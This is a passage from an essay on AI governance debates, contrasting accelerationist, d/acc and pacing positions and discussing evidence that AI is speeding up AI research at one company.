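D/acc is fairly close to the politics Leicht recommends. He points out that people who deny the need for any action cannot credibly argue for resilience as an alternative to restricting AI development. Buterin can make that argument credibly because he admits the danger. But he has also moved towards restraint himself, and the maximalists could cite him to warn that others who admit the danger will do the same.

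### Facts, values and tactics

Some of these disagreements would disappear if everyone had the same forecasts, especially of the speed of AI progress. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, observes that opponents of the AI company employees' letter on pacing want AI to go fast but imagine much slower progress than the letter's supporters expect. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* finds three claims in the letter: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. People who reject the first claim may oppose the letter even if they share its supporters' values.

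New evidence supports the first claim. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, the research organisation where she works. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is AI making overall progress twice as fast as the best rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. Cotra concludes from the report that Anthropic has probably crossed this threshold. If such gains compound, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. The evidence comes from one company, and the extrapolation may fail. But if AI speeds up the leader's research more than its rivals', the balance Verdon relies on will not last.

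Verdon could accept machines that peacefully replaced humanity, but Buterin could not, and better forecasts would not settle that disagreement. People who agree on how large the risk is can also disagree about how much risk to accept. Adam Kaufman, commenting on the LessWrong post *Winning the power to lose*, notes that not all accelerationists think the risk is close to zero.

Leicht disagrees with Leading the Future mostly about tactics, since he addresses people who want the benefits of advanced AI soon. Rao's case for pacing is also tactical if he and Verdon want the same future and differ only over the fastest way to reach it. Rao's case would be stronger if an accident led governments to shut down AI research, or if a long slowdown eventually produced more progress. If pacing simply let a small group decide who may build AI, Verdon would have the better argument.
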